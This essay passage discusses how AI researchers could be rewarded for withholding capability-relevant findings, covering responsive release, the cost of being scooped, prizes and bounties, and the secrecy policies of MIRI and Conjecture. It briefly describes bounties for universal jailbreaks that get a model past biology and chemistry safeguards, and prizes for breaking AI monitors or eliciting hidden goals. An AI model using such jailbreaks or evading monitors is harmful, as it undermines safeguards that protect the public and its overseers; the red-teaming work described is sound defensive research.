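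The delay did Seaborg and McMillan little harm, but the circumstances were unusual. Many of the people best able to judge the work soon joined the bomb project and knew who had discovered what. The project also gave physicists jobs while they couldn't build a public record. Most expected the secrecy to ease once the war ended, whereas an AI researcher who withholds a paper today has no similar event to wait for.

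The committee's work also left a visible gap in the journals. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, looked for American responses to his findings. He saw that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet intelligence already had information about British bomb research, so his letter was one of several warnings.

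If an AI lab stops publishing on one technique but still publishes on everything else, outsiders can draw the same inference. A lab that publishes very little reveals less, but its researchers lose far more of their public record.

### Responsive release

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed a standing version of this arrangement for AI labs. They drew on Hooke's example but misquoted his solution as "ut pondus sic tensio" ("as the weight, so the extension"). OrnaVerum's *Scientific Ciphers* (2024) lists that phrase as the answer to a different Hooke anagram.

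Under responsive release, researchers who make a potentially dangerous finding write it up as usual. They timestamp the paper and store it in an encrypted private repository, along with a short "security statement" explaining why they are not publishing. The paper stays there until another team publishes the same finding or a similar enough one. The first team then releases its paper and the security statement. If no such paper appears within a set period, the researchers may publish anyway.

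The repository would not be hard to build. Social scientists already register plans for their experiments in a dated archive that can keep the files private until a study ends. Wasil and colleagues consider the system most useful for algorithmic insights and for results like the Chinchilla scaling laws. They also hope the security statements will make caution more respectable, since researchers would get public credit for holding back.

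Wasil and colleagues admit three faults in their system. First, an author who kept a paper private would probably have to share citations and press coverage with the team that published first. Second, someone would have to decide whether two papers were similar enough, which is hard because AI findings often overlap only in part. For example, a rival might publish the rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion without giving the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The team with the private paper would want to claim priority for the rule, but releasing the full paper would also reveal the ratio. Third, the system could delay findings that safety researchers need, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting authors appeal for an exemption.

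Responsive release also depends on somebody else publishing, and since 2023 the leading labs have published much less about how they improve their models. If two labs make the same discovery and both keep it in private repositories, neither paper comes out and neither team gets credit, even though both labs can use the idea. The system would work best for findings that academics or more open companies are likely to reach, and it would also keep those findings private for the shortest time.

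### What does coming second cost?

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit scientists lose when another team publishes first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank before publishing. The archive dates each entry and can keep it private until the paper appears. When two teams deposit the same structure before either result is public, the records show that they were in a race and that neither copied the other. The archive also includes measures of each structure's quality, which makes the comparison fairer.

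The study covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Papers from scooped teams were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 24% less likely to become highly cited. Over five years, they received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers. In an earlier version of the study, Hill and Stein (2023) found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. The penalty for coming second is evidently much smaller than scientists tend to fear.

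These biologists were in much the same position as researchers who use a responsive release repository. Each losing team had a dated private record of its independent work, but still lost about a fifth of its citations. The timing is similar too, because a paper in the repository is already written and could appear within days of the rival's.

The loss could be larger for someone who might have published alone. Suppose the first paper published gets 100 citations and the second gets 79. If the two papers don't compete for citations, the author who held back has lost 21 citations, or 21%. But if the finding would have attracted 179 citations either way, that author could have had all of them by publishing first, and has lost 100, or 56%. For most papers, the loss is probably between 21% and 56%.

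An author who can prove a two-year lead might keep more credit than a scooped biologist, since the competing biologists often finished at around the same time. But AI researchers could have more trouble getting their claims accepted, because it's harder to tell when two teams have had the same idea about training a model than when they have solved the same protein structure. No one has measured the size of either effect. For a doctoral student who needs a job next year, the wait may matter more than the citations, because a paper in a private repository can't go on a public list of publications.

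### Recognition inside closed institutions

Some secretive employers have internal journals where researchers can publish for their colleagues. The US National Security Agency started one in 1956, and American nuclear weapons laboratories have classified journals. Authors get criticism from qualified readers, a reputation among their colleagues, and a written record they can cite when seeking promotion.

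Very little of this recognition reaches the outside world. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Academics in the United States reached the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, is named after the initials of three of them. GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The dated internal reports established that Ellis and Cocks had been first, but by then the Americans had received public credit for two decades.

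A large AI lab could set up an internal journal quite easily, and it employs many of the people whose opinions its researchers value. Promotions are also partly visible from outside, so another company can infer that a new head of research did something important, even if it may not know what. As people move between labs, they can vouch for former colleagues, although they also take ideas with them. These forms of credit would suit researchers who mainly want career rewards, but would do much less for those who publish mainly to advance knowledge.

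The more people read an internal journal, the harder it is to keep its contents secret. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each independently have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. Among n people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^n, which is 39% for 100 people and 92% for 500. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.) Labs that limit sensitive findings to small groups reduce this risk, but they leave fewer colleagues who can recognize good work.

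### When the author is a company or a model

Publishing a finding no longer guarantees that anyone gets personal credit for it. In May 2026, OpenAI released a paper disproving a conjecture on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and listed only "OpenAI" as the author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). After Anthropic announced its own disproof, a commenter on Computational Complexity joked that the field now had Claude, the company's AI model, as an author. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

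Most publishers don't accept AI systems as authors. Pennock (2026) defends this rule in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* because an AI system can't take moral responsibility for its work, so the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the results. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics, also affirms "the humanity of authorship," but according to *Quick clarification on authorship*, some mathematicians refused to sign it because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship.

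If a paper would carry only the company's name, a researcher who agrees not to publish it gives up little personal credit and should need less extra pay in return. The same applies to a commitment or a responsive release in the company's name. To motivate individual researchers, the private document would have to record who did what, and the company would have to let researchers point to it after they leave.

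Plenty of evidence shows that people still care about personal credit. In 2026 several thousand people signed a letter against a student mathematics contest that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to support. The signers feared, among other things, that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads," according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Both companies later withdrew, and the organizers changed the contest to focus on better proofs of old results. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged concerns about attribution in a statement on its responsibility to mathematicians.

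Junior researchers probably have the most to lose, because they don't yet have a reputation. One researcher told Hall, for *Scientific American*, that AI can feasibly automate the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. If a student has fewer papers and AI did much of the work on those, employers will need other evidence of ability, such as references or a test of how the student works.

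AI also makes dated private records easier to abuse. A researcher could deposit a thousand papers with different conclusions, then reveal only the one that another team later confirms. Writing those papers, or even summaries of them, used to take a lot of work, but a model can now draft them in an afternoon. A repository could limit how many papers each person may deposit, or ask for the experimental logs and code along with the text, since these are much harder to fake in bulk than conclusions.

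## Can prizes take the place of publication?

A prize pays a researcher for a result, but the sponsor decides separately who can see it. The Ansari X Prize, for example, paid for a private suborbital spaceflight and let the winner keep its technology, as Boudreau and Lakhani note in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015). Other sponsors require winners to publish everything or forbid them to publish anything.

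### Contests that require openness and bounties that forbid it

ARC Prize is a contest for AI systems that can solve unfamiliar puzzles. In 2026, entrants could receive their official scores only after releasing all their own code and methods under a license that lets anyone reuse them. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the organizers remove anyone in line for a prize who keeps their solution private.

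The rule makes useful engineering public. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which came out the same day as the 2026 results, explains how a top-ranked entry fitted a model with 176 billion parameters onto limited hardware. The method involved removing some of the model's components, storing others at three bits per number, and training the compressed version on the original's outputs. These ideas are relevant to capabilities because they make a large model cheaper to run. Frieder gets a paper from the work as well as a chance at the prize money. ARC Prize also gives awards for the best papers, so it adds a reward for publication rather than replacing publication.

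OpenAI pays for findings it wants to keep confidential. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get a model to answer all ten questions in a set about biology and chemistry despite its safeguards. The company vetted applicants, and a nondisclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had much the same terms in April 2026, with five questions instead of ten. In July 2026 the company turned it into an ongoing private program and doubled the top award to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

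The bounties show that a company can offer money for a secret finding, but a jailbreak is a rather special kind of finding. It helps people misuse a finished model but doesn't help anyone build a better one. OpenAI also knows exactly what it is looking for and can check a submission by typing it into the model.

### An experiment with open and hidden code

Boudreau and Lakhani tested how disclosure rules affect the work itself. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for cash, and 733 people signed up. Contestants had to write an algorithm for a Harvard Medical School problem: working out, quickly and accurately, which gene segments had formed each of 100,000 genetic sequences.

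The researchers ranked contestants by past performance, put them into sets of three with similar ratings, and randomly assigned each member of a set to a different group. In the open group, everyone could read a piece of code as soon as its author submitted it. In the hidden group, contestants could see each other's scores but couldn't read the code until the contest ended. The mixed group followed the hidden group's rule for a week and then the open group's.

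| | Hidden until the end | Hidden, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People worked harder when nobody could copy them. In the hidden group, 19% of those assigned submitted something, compared with 14% in the open group. Participants in the hidden group averaged 6.9 submissions and reported 14.1 hours of work, compared with 3.9 submissions and 10 hours in the open group, though only 60% answered the question about hours. The hidden group also explored more widely. Three experts sorted the submissions by which of ten techniques they combined, and found 27 combinations in the hidden group and 19 in the open group.

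The open group produced the best algorithm, with less than a third as many submissions. Its members quickly found the promising approaches and improved on each other's code. Anyone hoping to slow the spread of capability-relevant ideas would see the hidden group's lower top score as the intended result of secrecy, even though it would mean a worse tool for people working in genetics.

Openness didn't help everybody. Of the 33 people who submitted code in the open group, 30 had looked at other people's work, but their median score was slightly lower than the hidden group's. Perhaps only the stronger programmers could use what they read. If AI research works the same way, a published method would most help the labs that are already good at building models.

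Boudreau and Lakhani stress that running each rule only once greatly limits these results. They ran no repeats because they wanted big groups in which contestants would affect each other as they do in a real field. One lucky early submission in the open group could have set the direction for everyone else. The mixed group landed between the other two on most measures, which is somewhat reassuring. Even so, Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open contests generally produce better work. They place more weight on the trade-off, in which early disclosure encourages reuse but weakens the incentive to contribute.

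The prizes also differed. In the hidden group, the top five shared $1,000 a week. In the open group, half of the money went to the top five and half to the people whose code they said they had used, so first place was worth $250 a week instead of $500. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, argues that this makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in effort came from openness and how much from the smaller prizes.

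TopCoder announced the top contestants publicly, which may be the most relevant detail for AI researchers. For two weeks, people in the hidden group could earn a reputation while their methods stayed private. But none of the groups kept its code secret for good, so the experiment didn't test whether people would work as hard for a prize if nobody would ever see what they had done.

### Paying people to open their code early

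ARC Prize tried paying for early disclosure in 2026. Its newest track, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents into small games without telling them the rules or the goal. For the *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, ARC Prize set aside $75,000 for teams that released their solutions by deadlines in June and September, before the contest closed in November. After awarding the first $37,500, it told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy an official template or one of the winning entries.

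The second- and third-place entries in June both started from the same template, ran the same open model, showed it pictures of the game and asked for its next moves in the same format. That looks like the convergence in Boudreau and Lakhani's open group, although the winning team, Tufa Labs, had its model write and run its own Python code instead.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs opened its code in June and still won the whole track in December. One team's success can't show that early disclosure is harmless to the people who do it. But ARC Prize paid for disclosure separately, without taking money from the final prizes, which is a sensible way to reduce the trade-off. A sponsor that wanted to delay disclosure could similarly pay winners extra for every six months they kept a method private.

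### Two contests in AI alignment

Researchers who study AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, tried prizes before the field had much other funding. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019. Its four rounds attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears. The payouts were $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000. (LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four sums add up to $60,000.)

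In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation kept falling. In the discussion that followed, one organizer said the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that prestige was harder to supply. The main burden of running it was the time it took. The organizer also doubted that ten times the money would help, since it might mostly attract bad entries.

The payouts support the view that money wasn't the main attraction. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the sponsors had planned to give out only $5,000 in the first round, but tripled it because the entries were so good. That raised the average per entrant from about $125 to $375. By the last round the average was $2,000, but only ten people or teams entered. Entrants couldn't have known these averages beforehand, but they could see that the total on offer hadn't fallen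 sharply.

Several people in the discussion said they had stopped considering the prize because the winners were established researchers who would have done the work anyway. But Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round, said she probably wouldn't have written her winning essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. Another winner had developed an idea in their spare time while studying for a degree in a different subject. One commenter argued that a year was too short a trial, because people would plan months of work around a prize only if they trusted it to continue.

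The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to ARC Prize, ran a larger contest in early 2022 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to truthfully report information it holds that its human overseers can't check. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

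Neither contest tested secrecy. The AI Alignment Prize rewarded public essays, and under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants allowed the organizers to post their ideas with credit and could publish the ideas themselves after the contest. One winner chose to go without credit and appears in the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* as "P, who asked to remain anonymous," with a prize of $10,000.

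### How large would a prize have to be?

The ELK contest paid an average of about $1,390 per proposal. If an AI researcher who earns $200,000 a year values publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, a job that banned it would have to pay about 21% more, or an extra $42,000 a year. To earn that much from prizes, the researcher would need to submit 30 average ELK proposals a year.

This calculation is only an illustration. The premium comes from another field, and the ELK contest lasted less than two months, so nobody spent a year on an entry. The contest was also meant to introduce people to a problem, and entrants didn't have to give up publishing. But the calculation shows how a prize that looks generous to the winner can be a poor replacement for a salary premium, because the premium is certain and most people who enter a contest get nothing.

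If a researcher could enter one contest a year, with a chance p of winning a prize Z, the expected payment would match a wage premium W when:

p × Z = W

About 16% of ELK proposals won one of the 32 main prizes. At those odds, a prize Z would have to be about $259,000 to match a premium of $42,000, and a risk-averse researcher would want more. The largest ELK prize was $20,000. A lab could afford a prize of the size needed, but raising the researcher's salary would usually be simpler.

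Much larger AI prizes now exist. Faisal reports that ARC Prize gave out nearly $1 million in 2026, and that about $450,000 of it went to Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Chen's winnings would cover more than ten years of the premium in the example, but Chen also had to publish the winning method.

### What a secret prize can't give

When someone publishes a good paper, other researchers read it, use the result, find mistakes in it and remember who wrote it. If the work is entered for a secret prize instead, its only readers are a few judges, who may have agreed never to mention it afterwards.

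Researchers also need to see who contributed what before they can credit each other. David Dalrymple won a prize from the Alignment Research Center for an idea he had posted before the ELK contest began. He then estimated that reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri had doubled his chance of having the idea, and suggested that Viteri should get a quarter of the money. Dalrymple could trace this influence because both of them had been writing in public. In a secret contest, only the judges could have noticed the connection.

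A prize is of little use to a future employer who can't ask about it. Under OpenAI's bounty terms, successful applicants can't show anyone their prompts or describe what they found. The sponsor could reduce this problem by publishing the winner's name, the amount and a short description of the problem. Employers would at least know that somebody had judged the work to be good. In the hidden group of Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, a public ranking showed whose work had been judged good without revealing any code.

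Winning a prize helps a researcher's reputation only as much as people trust the judges, and outsiders can't check a secret decision. The Alignment Research Center awarded its prizes at its own discretion, as most sponsors do, but it also posted counterexamples showing why ideas failed, so entrants could dispute them. Anyone can download and run a winning ARC Prize system. If OpenAI turned down a jailbreak or gave it a smaller award for a "partial win," the researcher couldn't publish the exchange and ask colleagues whether the decision was fair.

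### Buying an idea before seeing it

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers in any market for ideas can't tell what an idea is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Patents get around this by giving the inventor legal rights over an idea that everyone can read, but someone selling a secret doesn't have that protection.

The Chinchilla ratio would have been almost impossible to sell. A DeepMind researcher who wanted a prize for it would have had to tell the judges the number, and they would then have had no reason to pay. With other ideas, even a full explanation isn't enough to judge their value. Boudreau and Lakhani observe that a buyer may have to experiment with an idea first, which for a new training method could mean paying for a large training run.

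A confidentiality agreement like OpenAI's stops the researcher from talking. To solve Arrow's problem, the researcher would need the buyer to promise not to use the idea without paying. Such a promise is hard to enforce inside an AI lab, where a judge might accidentally pass on a hint, or another team might reach the same idea a month later and be unable to prove it did so independently. A commitment made before submission would at least let the researcher prove what ideas they had at the time.

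Sponsors can avoid the problem in some cases by fixing the price in advance and testing the result without examining the method. ARC Prize scores systems on puzzles that entrants have never seen. A sponsor could test training methods similarly by giving every entrant the same data and computing power, then measuring the loss of the models they produce. But such a contest would measure small models, and a method that works well on them may fail on larger ones. The contest could also miss an idea like the Chinchilla rule, whose advantage shows mainly in large models.

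If the judges never learn the method, the sponsor pays for something it can't use. That could make sense for a charity that wants the idea to stay private, but the charity would be rewarding discoveries it hopes nobody will use. If an AI lab sponsors the prize and learns the method, it will probably use the method, and the prize then works much like a bonus for a trade secret.

### Prizes attract people to the problem

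Contests are a good way to get people to work on a problem. The Alignment Research Center said that helping newcomers understand its problem was a major purpose of the ELK contest. Teaching entrants is an advantage for safety research, but in capability-relevant work it could cancel out the benefit of keeping the winning idea secret, because the losers also learn a great deal and can use it elsewhere.

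ARC Prize's stated goals include increasing the number of researchers exploring new ideas and accelerating the discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) credited its benchmark with prompting several open-source methods in which a system repeatedly improves its own answer. It expected these methods to advance AI reasoning during 2026.

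Participation rose about sixfold from 2025 to 2026, even though entrants had to give away their code to win a prize. In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and 90 papers, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal gives the 2026 figures as 8,466 teams, 98,208 entries and 708 papers.

That growth can't all be attributed to prize money. The 2026 figures cover two competitions on the contest platform Kaggle instead of one, and some teams entered both. AI coding tools have also made it much easier to produce an entry. The number of teams hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although there were prizes in both years.

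The effect on AI progress is even less certain. The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, but the open models that entrants start from also improved a great deal over the same period. Tufa Labs said its early gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that its hand-built tools made the results worse. Some of these teams would have worked on similar problems without a contest.

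### Where a prize could still work

A prize has the best chance of replacing publication when the sponsor can describe what it wants and test whether it has received it. Examples include finding a flaw in a model's safeguards, breaking a proposed method for monitoring AI systems, and getting a model to reveal a hidden goal that the organizers trained into it. In each case the defenders need the details but the general public doesn't, at least until the problem is fixed. The work is also less likely to speed up AI development than a contest for better training methods.

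For a prize to take the place of publication, the sponsor would have to name the winners publicly and let them describe the achievement in general terms. Independent judges would help, particularly if they don't work for a company that could profit from the entries. Losing entrants should be free to publish unless their work is dangerous too, because otherwise the contest would silence many people and pay only a few. The sponsor would also have to promise to run the prize for several years. OpenAI's bounty now meets part of this standard, since it has a clear test, a fixed top award and no closing date. There appears to be no evidence yet on whether researchers consider it a fair exchange for a paper.

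ARC Prize has handled nearly 100,000 entries with automatic scoring, which removes most of the work that wore out the organizers of the AI Alignment Prize. Contests for open-ended ideas still need people to read the proposals. Judging 197 proposals was a large job in 2022, and a similar contest today could receive thousands drafted by AI models. Organizers could charge a small refundable fee or ask for working code, but either would put off some of the newcomers a contest is supposed to attract.

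No prize from 2025 or 2026 seems to have paid researchers specifically to keep a capability-relevant idea private. The largest recent effort to fund outside alignment research uses grants. For it, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have assembled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and chose 60 projects in the first round. A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so researchers don't risk months of unpaid effort. The funder and researchers can also agree at the start on which results to publish and which to hold back.

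## What do researchers gain from sharing work only with trusted colleagues?

In private sharing, a researcher passes a finding to chosen people who agree not to spread it. They can criticize the work, help with it, and offer their own unpublished results, whereas a researcher who enters a secret contest may have no readers except the judges. Small groups working on AI alignment have tried private sharing for years, and since 2025 the largest AI companies have exchanged some safety information in a similar way.

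### What a private circle can offer

In *Needed*, Kosoy (2020) asked alignment researchers to agree on rules for handling results that might be too dangerous to publish. She thought people who pledged to follow such rules would earn some trust, and that the most trusted would get to see unpublished work. Early access can save researchers from spending months on a method that others already know fails.

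One reader replied that openness helps researchers find collaborators, gain prestige and hear about flaws or dangers in their projects. The reader suspected that a preprint with five citations gets most of them from people who already know the author. If so, emailing the paper to those people would help the author nearly as much as posting it.

That is probably true of many obscure papers, but not of important ones. Google's researchers could not have named in advance everyone who would build on the transformer. Researchers who share privately give up these unexpected readers and the credit they bring. Those who worry about accelerating AI share privately in order to keep such readers away.

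A private circle also can't give its members a public record. Colleagues who have read the work can recommend its author to employers they know, which helps most if the circle includes people who hire. An employer who knows nobody in the circle has nothing to read and little reason to trust the references. Members may also get a narrow range of criticism, because people tend to trust those who share their assumptions.

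Hearing a secret can also restrict a researcher's own work. Suppose you promise to keep a colleague's idea private unless you come across it independently. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* warns that the secret may steer you, without your noticing, toward research that leads to the same idea. You might then publish the idea in good faith and still break the promise.

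### Why members expect something in return

Private sharing depends on members believing that others will contribute too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, makes this point about AI companies in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), and warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will expose them to competitors, regulators or lawsuits.

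A made-up example shows how the incentive works. Five researchers meet every month, and each can bring a finding that would save each of the others 10 hours. Contributing costs 24 hours, counting the time to write up the finding and the loss of a head start. If everyone contributes, each person gains 40 − 24 = 16 hours a month. Someone who listens and contributes nothing gains 40 hours, but only once if the others then exclude them. Contributing is the better choice when:

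δ × (n − 1) × b ≥ c

Here n is the number of members, b is what a finding is worth to each of the others, c is what a member loses by contributing, and δ is the chance that the group will meet again. In the example, δ must be at least 24/40, or 60%. Members who compete with each other have a higher c, because the others may use the finding to overtake them. People who expect to change jobs soon have a lower δ.

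The calculation depends on the others noticing when someone withholds results. That is often difficult, because a member who shares nothing may have found nothing. Small groups whose members know each other's work are more likely to be able to tell the difference.

Newcomers to a private circle are at a disadvantage because they have no record of contributing or of keeping secrets. They also don't know what the group is working on, so they can't easily prepare something it would want. Existing members risk a leak as soon as they admit someone, while any benefit comes later. In open science, a student can read the literature and respond with a good paper. People who have already built a reputation in public can enter a private circle more easily.

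### How many people can keep a secret?

Wasil and colleagues' formula assumes that people leak independently of each other. For 100 people who are each 99.5% reliable, it gives a 39% risk of a leak. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, made a similar calculation for 30 less reliable people. The table extends both examples.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance of a leak among 30 people | Largest group with at most a 10% chance of a leak |
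|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 14% | 21 |
| 99% | 26% | 10 |
| 95% | 79% | 2 |
| 90% | 96% | 1 |

The chance of a leak depends heavily on whether people leak independently. Suppose 100 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret. The chance that it gets out is 39% if they leak independently, but only 0.5% if the sole way it could leak is for a hacker to break into the server they all use. If no two people would ever leak the same secret, the chance is 50%. Even if we knew exactly how reliable each person was, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, because leaks may not be independent. Low morale, for example, could make several people careless at once.

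An average also hides differences between people. A group of 99 perfectly discreet people and one who talks half the time has an average reliability of 99.5%, but its chance of a leak is 50%. Leaving out that one person would reduce the risk far more than leaving out ten of the others.

The formula doesn't account for time either. If each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance of a leak among 100 people over five years is 92%, the same as among 500 people over one year. The formula also treats a remark to a spouse the same as a post on a public forum, though the remark may go no further.

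### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried private research on a large scale. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update*. He thought that a better understanding of how to align AI might also make AI easier to build, and that nobody could easily tell in advance whether it would. MIRI's work might turn out to resemble either of two older ideas. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower bounds on the result of a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central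 to the discovery of methods that can.

The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares wrote that he and others had been avoiding ideas whose effects on AI capabilities they hadn't yet worked out. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. These are the researchers' own impressions, and there was no comparison group.

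Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and show donors that its work deserved support. It would do less to speed up other people's research, and keeping secrets would take effort. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw one benefit for everybody else. He said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the step would at least produce evidence about what happens when an AI research group limits sharing this way.

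MIRI continued to attract staff and donations at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. In 2020 donors gave about $6.4 million, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. But applicants and donors could judge MIRI by the work it had already published over many years, which they couldn't do for a new group with the same policy.

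In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved to different projects. By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

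Secrecy may have had little to do with the failure, since ambitious research often fails and Soares did not blame the policy. But it kept outsiders from finding any flaw in the theory. It also left departing staff with less to show employers, who can judge how well a researcher thinks from a published paper even if the approach failed. MIRI's researchers did publish other work during those years, which would have reduced this disadvantage for some of them.

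Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when it was becoming more secretive but had not yet announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls that researchers were told not to even ask each other what they were working on, in case someone had to admit to having a secret project. They were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, and the executive could connect people doing similar work. Taylor says she learned almost nothing about the secret work.

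She also recalls pressure not to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real discussion would make it arrive sooner. She became afraid that writing about AI, even in general terms, could do great harm. This is one person's recollection, and a former colleague has disputed parts of it, but it suggests that secrecy can either free researchers to think or make them anxious about their ideas, depending on whether they can talk to the people around them.

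The closed retreats that Soares described worked because everyone present could speak openly. An organization that divides its staff into separate projects to prevent leaks gives up some of that benefit. Its researchers can't publish, and they also get little criticism from colleagues on other projects.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture formalized such divisions in its *Information Hazard Policy* (July 2022). The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as a technique for training models faster. It even covers the fact that Conjecture is using a technique someone else has already published, because revealing this could draw attention to the technique.

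| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before more people can know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator, to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, which may include other organizations | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

A member who wants to add someone to a secret project first talks to the project leader, then gives everyone else on the project a chance to object. A coordinator settles disagreements and can veto even a unanimous decision. Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture until 2026, took this role and had access to every secret. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

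Conjecture hoped that clear rules for sharing information would make it easier to work with other organizations. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a version of the rules written for LessWrong with more of the reasoning, argues that two groups can speak more freely if each knows what the other will repeat. The main penalty for breaking an agreement between organizations was a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough because alignment researchers were a small community. The penalty would be weaker in a larger field, where someone with a bad reputation in one group could find work in another.

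Conjecture didn't want secrets to become a source of prestige. A junior engineer might know things that a senior one didn't, and nobody was supposed to treat that as a sign of status. The rule makes sense for security, because people who enjoy having secrets may also enjoy hinting at them, but it removes one of the few rewards that a closed institution can easily give.

Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that secrecy can be lonely. Most of its employees got most of their social contact from coworkers, and they often talked about their projects. The company considered letting people combine secret and open projects, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret for emotional support. It promised neither, and said it should generally avoid employing people who had trouble keeping secrets. It also recognized that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, which is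 another reason to doubt that each person's reliability is fixed.

One reader on LessWrong thought that requiring everyone to agree would be slow, and that waiting for outside advisers could stretch a decision from days to months. The same reader pointed out that if only Leahy knew every secret, he couldn't discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone, and suggested that a second person should know them all. Another reader observed that the more people knew a secret, the more had to agree before Conjecture could relax the restrictions on it, even though widely known secrets are the hardest to keep.

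These readers were judging the policy before they could see how it worked. One asked for an update in six months, then added that Conjecture might have trouble providing one without leaking something. Outsiders learn of a secret only if it leaks, so even a successful policy gives them little evidence that it works.

### Letting outsiders into a lab's private research

A lab can share its work with more people without publishing it by admitting selected outside researchers to its private research space. The visitors would promise to keep what they learn confidential, and in return they would read unpublished work, talk to the staff and perhaps use internal models. The lab would get criticism from people who don't depend on it for promotion.

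Outside safety researchers often have to guess what the labs are doing. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that they may repeat work a lab has already done, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a lab must be working on it. The essay draws on conversations with current and former lab employees, who agreed that some safety research stays internal. Some of this may be safety hoarding, but according to the essay, lack of time and other ordinary reasons probably explain most of it.

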